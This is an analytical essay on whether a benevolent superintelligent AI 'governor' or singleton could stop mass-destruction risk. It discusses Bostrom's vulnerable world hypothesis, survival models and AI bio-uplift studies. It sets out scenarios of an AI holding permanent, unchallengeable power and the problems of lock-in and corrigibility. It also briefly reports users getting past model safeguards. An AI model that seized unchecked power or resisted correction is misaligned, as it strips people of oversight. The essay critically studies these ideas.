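# A benevolent, nearly omnipotent governor as the answer to mass-destruction risk, and whether a friendly AI could fill the role

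## The argument for a benevolent ruler with near-total power

The argument for a benevolent governor is part of the study of global catastrophic risks, which are events that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization. Killing a million people has so far taken an army or a state, but some writers expect biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to put that power within reach of small groups and eventually individuals. If that happens, they argue, only an authority with near-total power and good intentions could keep the world safe permanently, and only an AI could be such an authority.

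"Governor" here means a hypothetical authority that is well-intentioned and able to stop almost any act of mass destruction anywhere. An AI governor would be a superintelligence, meaning it would far exceed people in almost every kind of thinking. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed the idea piecemeal over several decades, and most defend only part of it.

### The premises

Put together, the pieces make an argument with seven premises:

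1. Technology spreads destructive power, so that ever smaller groups, and in the end individuals, can kill very large numbers of people.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use that power.
3. The threat of punishment does not deter those few.
4. States cannot stop all of them in time.
5. Only an authority of near-total reach can therefore keep the world safe for good.
6. That authority must be benevolent, or it is itself the disaster.
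7. Only a friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are and stay good for people, could have both the reach and the benevolence.

The conclusion is that lasting safety depends on a friendly AI that governs the world.

Evidence can bear directly on the claims about weapons, motives, deterrence and the reach of states. The limits of deterrence are the easiest to see, because a threat works on people who have something to lose, and someone who wants to die along with everybody else has nothing a court could take away. It is much harder to know how many such people there are and how close they are to obtaining suitable weapons.

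The step from failing states to an all-powerful governor is an argument by elimination, so it works only if every alternative would fail, including slower research in dangerous fields, better vaccines and tighter control of laboratory equipment. The argument also depends on requiring safety "for good". Any yearly chance of catastrophe that does not shrink adds up to near-certainty over enough years, so a remedy that only lowers the risk looks inadequate to anyone who insists on permanent safety. Much weaker measures could be enough for a reader who would settle for a safer century.

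Even if only a friendly AI governor could secure the world, it would not follow that people should try to build one, because the attempt might go wrong and do more harm than the danger it was meant to end.

### From Hobbes to the supersingleton

The oldest part of the argument comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651) he observed that people are roughly equal in their power to kill, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Without a common power that they all fear, each has reason to strike first, and nobody is secure enough to farm, trade or build. Hobbes proposed that everyone hand the right to use private force to one sovereign, whose authority nobody may divide and whom subjects may not lawfully punish. Their duty to obey lasts as long as the sovereign can protect them.

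Hobbes did not require the sovereign to be good, because he thought the worst that any government does to its people was slight compared with the miseries of civil war. In an age of pikes and muskets, one could at least defend that view. A ruler with near-total power could do far worse than a civil war, so the modern argument needs a premise about benevolence. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short essay on machine rule, argues in Hobbes's terms that things could go very badly if Leviathan acquires a superintelligent brain, because governments make their own laws and even the best of them have tortured people when they believed their survival was at stake. Hobbes also left sovereigns in a state of war with one another, on the ground that their subjects could still work and prosper, but subjects can't rely on that when weapons let one person devastate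 several countries.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean that AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals take actions that benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any design that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a design would fail in the long run, so the goals themselves have to hold up however capable the AI becomes.

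Late in that book-length text, Yudkowsky describes what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator of a computer network. A friendly superintelligence becomes the operating system of the whole Solar System. People go on living as they choose, on Earth or as minds running on computers, and the Sysop intervenes when someone tries to harm someone else. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything he likes with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house, he gets an error message.

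Yudkowsky argues for one Sysop, rather than many independent communities each with its own AI, by comparing new AIs to cards being turned over. Most might be good, but sooner or later the ace of spades appears, an aggressor that swallows everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. The problem remains even if defence turns out to be stronger than attack, because a cruel ruler could then torture trillions of minds behind walls that no outsider can breach. His argument is about AIs rather than human terrorists, but the reasoning also applies to the second premise, since the worst kind of actor turns up once there are enough independent actors.

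The same text contains an early defence of the view that a machine could hold such power safely. Yudkowsky wrote that people fear power because humans have an evolved tendency to abuse it, and he saw no reason to extend that fear to minds in general. He made his conclusion strictly conditional on the claim that power corrupts only humans. Even if that claim is true, it is not enough to show that an AI would be safe, because an AI with no appetite for power might still have bad goals.

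He was more guarded about the Sysop than later summaries might suggest. He called it his personal opinion, and said that a friendly AI, rather than its programmers, would have to work out from its basic values and the facts whether a single operating system would do any good. If it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with power, the same values would favour many independent civilizations. Elsewhere in the text he was bolder, writing that for other dangerous technologies a Sysop "would obviate problems entirely", though he added that trustworthy AIs would make the world considerably calmer even without such rule.

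The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the political form of this idea a "singleton" and defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept covers more than world governments such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A moral code that enforces itself everywhere could also qualify, as could a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Such a machine might stay so far in the background that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

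Bostrom argued that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers cannot. His examples were arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, the seizure of everything by whoever first gets a decisive technology, and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. He did not include mass murder by a lone individual. His argument against a singleton was that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A bad singleton would not face the emigration, competition or better examples abroad that a badly run state faces today.

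Benevolence matters so much because nothing outside the governor can check its power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) begins from Montesquieu's observation that people with power tend to abuse it, and develops a model in which even a selfish superintelligence trades with humans instead of robbing them, provided that humanity can credibly punish it for misbehaving. If this held for the governor, benevolence would hardly be essential. But a singleton such as this governor can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, so the threat of punishment would not be credible and the model's reassuring result does not apply.

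In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a milder machine ruler, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people that would guard humanity for a limited time. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, drew the full conclusion. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argued that dual-use technologies, those with both peaceful and violent applications, are giving unprecedented offensive capabilities to people and groups outside any government. Some scholars had answered that states should become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres objected that the spread of these capabilities also undermines the capacity of states to enforce the law, so that the proposed watchman is losing his strength just when he needs it. The only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is a "supersingleton":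 a singleton that a friendly superintelligence runs, on the basis of a "post-singularity social contract". (The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world.)

*Book review AI safety and security*, a LessWrong review of the anthology containing Torres's chapter, describes the proposed ruler as an "enlightened despot" that would restrain states as well as everyone else. Torres reached this proposal by elimination. In the podcast interview *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019), the conversation moves from people who would kill everyone, to giving up dangerous technology, to mass surveillance and its false alarms, and only then to benevolent superintelligent government. The discussion next turns to why anyone should advocate something so fantastical.

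Torres concluded that the argument gives a new reason to prioritize research on the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI above the human level improves human well-being. Torres (2018), in *Facing disaster*, had already included this problem among three "Great Challenges" for the century: environmental degradation, the spread of destructive capabilities across society, and algorithms that surpass human intelligence but have the wrong values. The supersingleton is thus a proposal to escape the danger from destructive capabilities by solving the control problem, and failing to solve it would leave humanity facing both dangers.

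Torres's later work has a different emphasis. Singularity Weblog's conversation *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* covers the dangers of radical longtermism, a strong form of the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In 2025, Torres examined how rival ethical views would judge human extinction caused by superintelligence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

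Bostrom gave the most careful statement of the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

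Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. The physicist who discovered the easier method in 1933 could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have found it too, and no government could have removed glass and metal from the world. In Bostrom's telling, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

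The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 percent is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

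The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the present order, and it has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before they commit it. States lack the means to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out illegal acts, including acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
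- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. The world contains a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human range of aims. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

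The apocalyptic residual supports both the second and third premises of the governor argument, because Bostrom holds that with sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every culprit. His vulnerable world hypothesis is broader than the governor argument, since it also covers weapons that give states an incentive to strike first, slight harms by millions of people that add up to ruin, and experiments that go wrong. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the fear of murderous individuals were misplaced.

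The remedies differ as well. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He does not say that an AI must do the governing. Under his hypothesis, powerful international institutions would suffice, as would a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. He also thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could contain a considerable part of the danger from individuals, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's claim that states are losing control. Someone could accept everything in Bostrom's paper and still reject the last premise of the governor argument.

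Bostrom claims that the hypothesis provides a reason in favour of mass surveillance and world government. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and other reasons might outweigh it. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he adds that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He doesn't judge whether the measures would be good on balance. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks, and warns readers not to take this silence as a sign that the objections are weak. Writers who cite the paper as a plea for global surveillance overstate its claim.

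### Two meanings of "stable"

Advocates of a governor promise a stable world, which can mean either that the risk of catastrophe stays low or that nobody can overthrow the governor. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom uses the first sense when he calls the world stabilized against a vulnerability if it has left the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that prevents the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. In the earlier note, he uses the second sense when he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge.

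How well an arrangement limits the risk of mass destruction is separate from how long it lasts. A treaty with strict inspections might keep the risk low for thirty years and then collapse when a large country withdraws. A world dictatorship might be impossible to remove and still run dangerous experiments or kill millions of its own subjects.

The argument requires a governor that both keeps the risk of catastrophe low and stays in power. A stable regime would be worthless if catastrophe remained likely under it, because reducing that risk is the whole purpose of having a governor. The safety is also meant to be permanent, but it lasts only as long as the governor does. If the governor falls, the dangerous technologies remain, and so do the people who would use them. Those people would have an obvious reason to attack the governor, since its fall would leave them free to pursue their other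 plans. Even a small chance of collapse matters over long periods. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

The proposal is alarming because the governor's rule would be permanent. The powers that protect a good governor from being overthrown would also protect a bad one. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs in which nobody can any longer displace a set of values or rulers. Mistakes in the governor's values would last as long as its rule, unless it were also corrigible, meaning that it let people correct it or shut it down without resistance. But then the wrong people might shut it down. An advocate can reply that the governor need only hold power until humanity has found something better, as Goertzel's nanny was meant to do. That reply gives up permanence and makes the proposal depend on the governor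 handing over power successfully.

### The questions to settle

Assessing the argument can take less work if one first asks how large the danger is and whether ordinary measures can contain it. If the danger is small or containable, nobody has to decide whether a machine could rule justly.

1. How large is the danger from individuals and small groups, and is it growing?
2. Would weaker remedies hold it down well enough, and for long enough?
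3. What would the governor have to be able to see, know and prevent?
4. Would it have to be an AI, or could human institutions with good tools do the same work?
5. Could anyone establish that an AI governor was benevolent before it had power over everyone, and that it would stay so afterwards?
6. How could it take office without a war or a coup? *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and recalls that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. Rivals who saw a governor coming might reason as he did.
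7. Could people keep the power to correct or remove it without handing the same power to those it exists to stop?
8. Could its rule be legitimate? In republican political theory a person suffers domination by living under another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it, and a kind governor would still hold such power.
9. Would it remove more danger than it creates? The reckoning has to include the road to the governor. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the vulnerable world hypothesis to superintelligence itself: the main danger lies in the technological power it confers, including cheap "recipes for ruin", and research that makes AI controllable also speeds its development. Timing counts as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that some of the challenges of rapid AI progress will come before any aligned superintelligence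 exists to help with them, and a governor that arrives after the first catastrophe has missed the one it was for.

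## Estimating the danger from individuals and small groups

Nobody has yet had a weapon with which a few people could end civilization, so there is no past rate of attacks to estimate from, as there is for air travel accidents. An estimate has to combine a guess at how many people could carry out such an attack with a guess at how likely each of them is to do it. The argument for a governor depends on both, because they determine how close prevention must come to perfect.

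### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom calls the danger from individuals and small groups a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. If a single attack does more damage, the world can count as vulnerable even when attacks are harder to carry out.

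In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, people can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, metal and glass. Even then, one person could hardly bring down civilization, since building hundreds of bombs and moving them unnoticed to hundreds of cities would still be very hard. The world is vulnerable in this scenario because hundreds of different people would each destroy a city. If five semi-skilled people instead needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a rich terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.

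Bostrom then supposes that five people working for a year could instead make a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. He calls this scenario "moderately easy bio-doom" and expects that it would probably destroy civilization within a few years. A police force that stopped 99 out of 100 bombers would save most cities, but if it stopped 99 out of 100 groups with such a pathogen, the remaining group would still cause a catastrophe. This is why biotechnology dominates this literature and why advocates of a governor want prevention to be almost perfect.

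Bostrom infers from the variety of human motives that for any act, however self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. This variety is a good reason to think the fraction is above zero, but it doesn't show how large the fraction is.

### A model with two unknowns

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a simple mathematical model to estimate how long technical civilizations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. In the model, E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who control some means of ending civilization, and P is each actor's probability of setting it off in a given year, whether through malice, mental illness, stupidity, accident or any other cause.

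The chance that one actor does nothing in a given year is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all E of them do nothing is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years this gives:

survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

To find the median survival time, set this expression equal to one half and take logarithms, so that y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is very small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and the result simplifies to:

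median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Doubling either the number of capable actors or the chance that each of them acts halves a civilization's median survival time. The cumulative risk that the civilization ends reaches 5 percent in less than a thirteenth of that time.

To estimate E, Sotos assumed that the dangerous technology would be a genetic technique not yet invented, and looked for people who might be able to use it. He searched PubMed, the main database of medical research, and found about 585,000 publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, with more than 1.5 million author names. Of those names, 179,765 appeared on five or more publications.

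He had no comparable source for P, so he tried different values. Applied to all eight billion people on Earth, a yearly chance of one in ten million would mean that about 800 people a year would end civilization, deliberately or by accident, if they had the means. A chance of one in a billion would mean eight. The table shows what the formula gives for Sotos's 179,765 authors.

| P (per person per year) | One attack or accident expected every | Median survival | Chance of lasting 100 years | Share to be stopped for a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 years |
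|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 56 years | 39 years | 17% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 560 years | 390 years | 84% | 97% |
| 1 in a billion | 5,600 years | 3,900 years | 98% | 71% |

The last column assumes a target of a 95 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, which allows a yearly risk of about 0.005 percent. With P at one in ten million, the yearly risk is about 1.8 percent, roughly 350 times the allowed level, so somebody would have to stop all but one in every 350 attempts.

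The top row requires stopping 99.7 percent of attempts, which no police force manages for any crime, and it is the strongest numerical case for a governor that the model can supply. In the bottom row, stopping seven attempts in ten would be enough for a thousand years, and the chance of a safe century would be 98 percent even if none were stopped. The two rows differ only in the value of P, which nobody has measured.

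Cooper's earlier model, published in 2013, seems more optimistic. According to Sotos's summary, Cooper assumed a population of ten billion, growing by 2 percent a year, in which each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills about half of humanity. He defined extinction as fewer than 4,000 people left alive and found that the mean time to reach it was 8,000 years.

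That figure is less comforting than it sounds, because Cooper's inputs imply about a thousand plague releases in the first year. Humanity could last so long only because each plague also kills potential attackers, until a small remnant grows back about as fast as new attacks reduce it. The first release would probably meet Bostrom's 15 percent standard for devastation. Sotos treats the first use as the end, and with Cooper's inputs his formula gives a median survival of about six hours.

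### How far to trust the inputs

Sotos counts an actor in E only if the actor has the complete means of attack, which includes making the weapon and delivering it in sufficient quantity. By that definition, he puts E today at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The 179,765 authors might join them if someone discovered the right technique, so the median of 39 years applies to a hypothetical world after that discovery. Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With P at one in ten million, the median would then be about 700 years, with a 1 percent chance of the end within the first decade.

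Authorship is also a rough measure of ability. The list includes statisticians and laboratory heads who have not handled a sample in years, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. The list leaves out technicians, students, and industrial or military scientists who do not publish.

The basic model holds both E and P constant, which Sotos considers unlikely in any real civilization. He also offers a correction for when E grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 2 percent growth, the median of 39 years falls only to 29, but the median of 3,900 years falls to about 220, by which time some 14 million people would have the power to end civilization. Sotos warns that such growth becomes absurd over long periods. Even so, the optimistic figure of 3,900 years holds only if dangerous ability eventually stops spreading or defences keep up with it.

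The variation in P also matters. Sotos points out that someone who learns the necessary skills in order to end civilization has a P of 1, and a single such person is enough. An average taken over working scientists, nearly all of whom entered the field for other reasons, could miss that person entirely. He also argues that any spread of P around its average shortens survival. This is true of differences between people, but uncertainty about the general level of P has the opposite effect. If everyone's P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 42 percent, almost all of it from the lower value. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives a chance of about one in 9,000. Using a single best guess for P can therefore make long survival look nearly impossible when the odds are not far from even.

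The actors are unlikely to be independent of one another. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would make more people think of doing the same. P can also change with politics. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who turns against humanity because of her persecution in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but if Ćirković is right, harsh measures against the residual could enlarge it.

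Sotos also assumes that attacks never fail and that there are no near misses. A real plague might kill 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, and then burn out. His model excludes such an event, although it would be the worst mass murder in history and would probably change every government's attitude to laboratories immediately. Leaving out near misses makes the model underestimate both how well societies learn and how much harm they suffer short of collapse.

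The formula has no separate term for defence. Sotos says that E reflects the balance between attack and defence, so a good vaccine or detection system lowers E by making some people's weapons useless. A count of authors is not adjusted for this, so the survival figures in the table describe a world in which every defence fails. Sotos does give reasons for expecting defence to lag behind, including that each new pathogen may need its own remedy, produced in billions of doses before the disease takes hold. The author count does not measure how well defences and controls on access could work.

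### Who has tried

The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Nielsen (2024) recalls in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the cult tried in the 1980s and 1990s to develop or acquire weapons to kill nearly all humans. Bostrom names Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

Aum is close to a pure example of the apocalyptic residual and is strong evidence that some people would use such weapons. Al-Qaeda fits less well. It was willing to kill on an enormous scale, but its political aims required some of humanity to survive, and it might have hesitated to release a pathogen that it couldn't keep from infecting its own supporters.

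Both groups fell far short of what they wanted. Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its deadliest attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed little more than a dozen people. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 in September 2001 with hijacked airliners. On this record, the barrier has been ability rather than motive, which is reassuring only as long as mass destruction stays difficult. We can also infer little from it about P for individuals, because a lone person with Aum's wishes and no laboratory would probably have tried nothing and so would not appear in the record.

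Recent evidence from AI companies concerns people with far more skill. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases of worrying biological requests. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the requests came from scientists and state-backed research groups. One user with ties to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models.

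The cases don't fully support the article's headline. Anthropic itself stressed that intent is hard to judge in this field because vaccine developers use many of the same methods, and its head of threat intelligence said that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon. The cases show capable institutions doing risky research, which adds to P through accidents and leaks even if nobody involved intends harm. They show no sign of a lone destroyer, though such a person might well have used an unmonitored model.

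### Whether AI turns beginners into capable attackers

If AI can replace years of training, counting published scientists is the wrong way to estimate E. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no written procedures and no teacher. Their tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

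The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants with AI did somewhat better on finer measures, including 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups, however, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

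The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also say the result should not be used as a worst-case estimate. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available.

Across both groups, nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks in two months without a teacher, which matters as much as the difference between the groups. This is far from making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate exercises. Still, some beginners managed manual work that is supposed to be too difficult for amateurs.

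AI made a much larger difference on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and its models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. By mid-2025, then, AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier but little of the barrier of hands-on work. Since E counts only people who can do the whole job, it had probably grown far less than the test scores alone would suggest.

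For newer models, the main public evidence is what developers publish at release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this a conservative judgment and restricts access accordingly.

It placed the model below its higher threshold, at which an AI could stand in for the few world-class specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make mistakes only an expert would catch. In its tests, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward.

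The higher threshold matters more for Sotos's E because a weapon able to end civilization would more likely be something new. A known disease could kill a great many people, but governments have some idea what to expect from it. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its decision on this threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the newest version was still below the threshold, but he was not convinced that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

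Other developers report similarly mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the company's provisional thresholds on every test for its highest level of biological risk. But the model scored 48 percent on a test of diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, compared with 36 percent for a strong PhD scientist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The developers concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial had few participants and one extreme result, covered one pathogen, and involved no laboratory work.

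Most of these judgments come from the companies that sell the models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence, calls for new tests developed with third parties, larger trials with human participants, and independent risk assessments. Until that work is done, the system cards provide better evidence that the danger is rising than that it remains below any particular level.

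### Whether the danger is growing

The first premise of the governor argument is that ever smaller groups can kill ever more people. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this trend exists in his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People in the technology world were warning that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft, hacking and financial crashes let small groups do more and more damage, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed this for any of them.

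He also cited Kevin Kelly's 2012 assertion that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and remarks by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

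Hanson also worried that reasoning from unlikely but extreme scenarios could mislead policy, particularly since equally extreme scenarios count against more government. He compared this to the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law.

Hanson's objection is strong against the premise as a statement about the past but weaker as a forecast, because the data he asked for record damage already done, while the premise concerns what people will become able to do. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, the number of deaths that small groups cause could stay flat for centuries and then reach billions in one year. A flat line would therefore appear both in a safe world and in a vulnerable one shortly before the discovery that makes such killing possible.

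Nielsen is on the other side of this dispute but just as frank about the evidence. He presents his rising curve of individual destructive power as a heuristic and says that nobody today knows a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. He expects that someone will eventually discover one. He suspects that whether people share this expectation depends on their training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter that many economists lack. A detailed example might settle the argument, but those who worry most about such recipes have good reason not to publish one.

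Repeating the kind of trial that Hong and colleagues ran would be a safer way to gather evidence. If about 19 in 20 beginners kept failing the same harmless tasks with each year's AI models, Hanson's doubt would gain weight. A steep rise in the number who finish would be a warning, before anyone was killed, that the ability to attack was spreading.

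## Checking whether weaker remedies would be enough

Even if the danger from small groups is real, the argument for a governor works only if no milder remedy would be enough. Bostrom considers six such remedies: giving up dangerous research, changing people's motives, keeping secrets, controlling materials, deterring attackers and taking more care. He finds that each is only a partial solution.

He means that none of them gives civilization a general ability to survive whatever technology comes next. Someone who runs a biosecurity programme only has to deal with the handful of weapons that might plausibly arrive in the next few decades. A remedy can be good enough for that even if it offers no general protection.

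### Giving up or delaying a technology

Stopping technological development would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more sympathetic to holding back particular technologies. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the danger.

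Narrow restraint works only if people can tell beforehand which research is dangerous and can persuade nearly everyone to leave it alone. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, even a US ban on nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories fails. Physics departments close, and the expelled students speculate about the reason until some of them work it out. If none of them talks, scientists abroad still make the same discovery. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

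Ćirković thinks Bostrom dismisses this remedy too quickly. He argues that a driver who knows nothing about cars might think a breakdown hopeless, but a mechanic with a good mental map of the engine fixes it routinely. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments can see which paths lead to black balls and avoid them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policies rather than a refutation.

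The comparison with a mechanic is weaker than it looks, because a mechanic works on a machine that people have designed and repaired many times, while nobody has seen the unexplored branches of technology. Ćirković answers that experts have often called things impossible that later became ordinary, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. This is a good reason to try to map those branches, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it.

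A successful map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen cites a warning from the biologist Kevin Esvelt about researchers who look for animal viruses that could cause pandemics, rank them by threat and share their genomes. A map of all ruinous technologies would give attackers the same kind of help on a larger scale.

### Developing the protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. Nielsen's example is a missile shield, which has a very different effect if it arrives before long-range nuclear missiles than after them.

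Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist's work must at least make the discovery happen sooner, since otherwise it would be a waste of time. Delaying a technology by even a month could be valuable if it would be dangerous until a defence exists.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a political programme in 2023 and called it "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. He proposed speeding up technologies that make attack harder without putting a central authority in charge of everyone's safety. Against pandemics, this means better ventilation and air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air, early detection and faster vaccines. Sotos's worry that every new pathogen may need its own remedy applies less to filters and ultraviolet light,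 because they can work against an airborne germ that nobody has identified yet.

It is unclear whether societies will pay for such protection. Nielsen argues for optimism because interpersonal violence has fallen over the past four centuries even as technology made individuals more powerful. He concludes that institutions have so far increased safety faster than technology has reduced it.

He also explains that markets supply safety well when the customer bears the danger and can see it, but do much worse with harms that are slow, hard to see or spread across everyone. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. But when refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, they used chemicals called CFCs, which turned out to damage the ozone layer.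 It took an international treaty to end their use, and it helped that DuPont, the largest producer, had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade.

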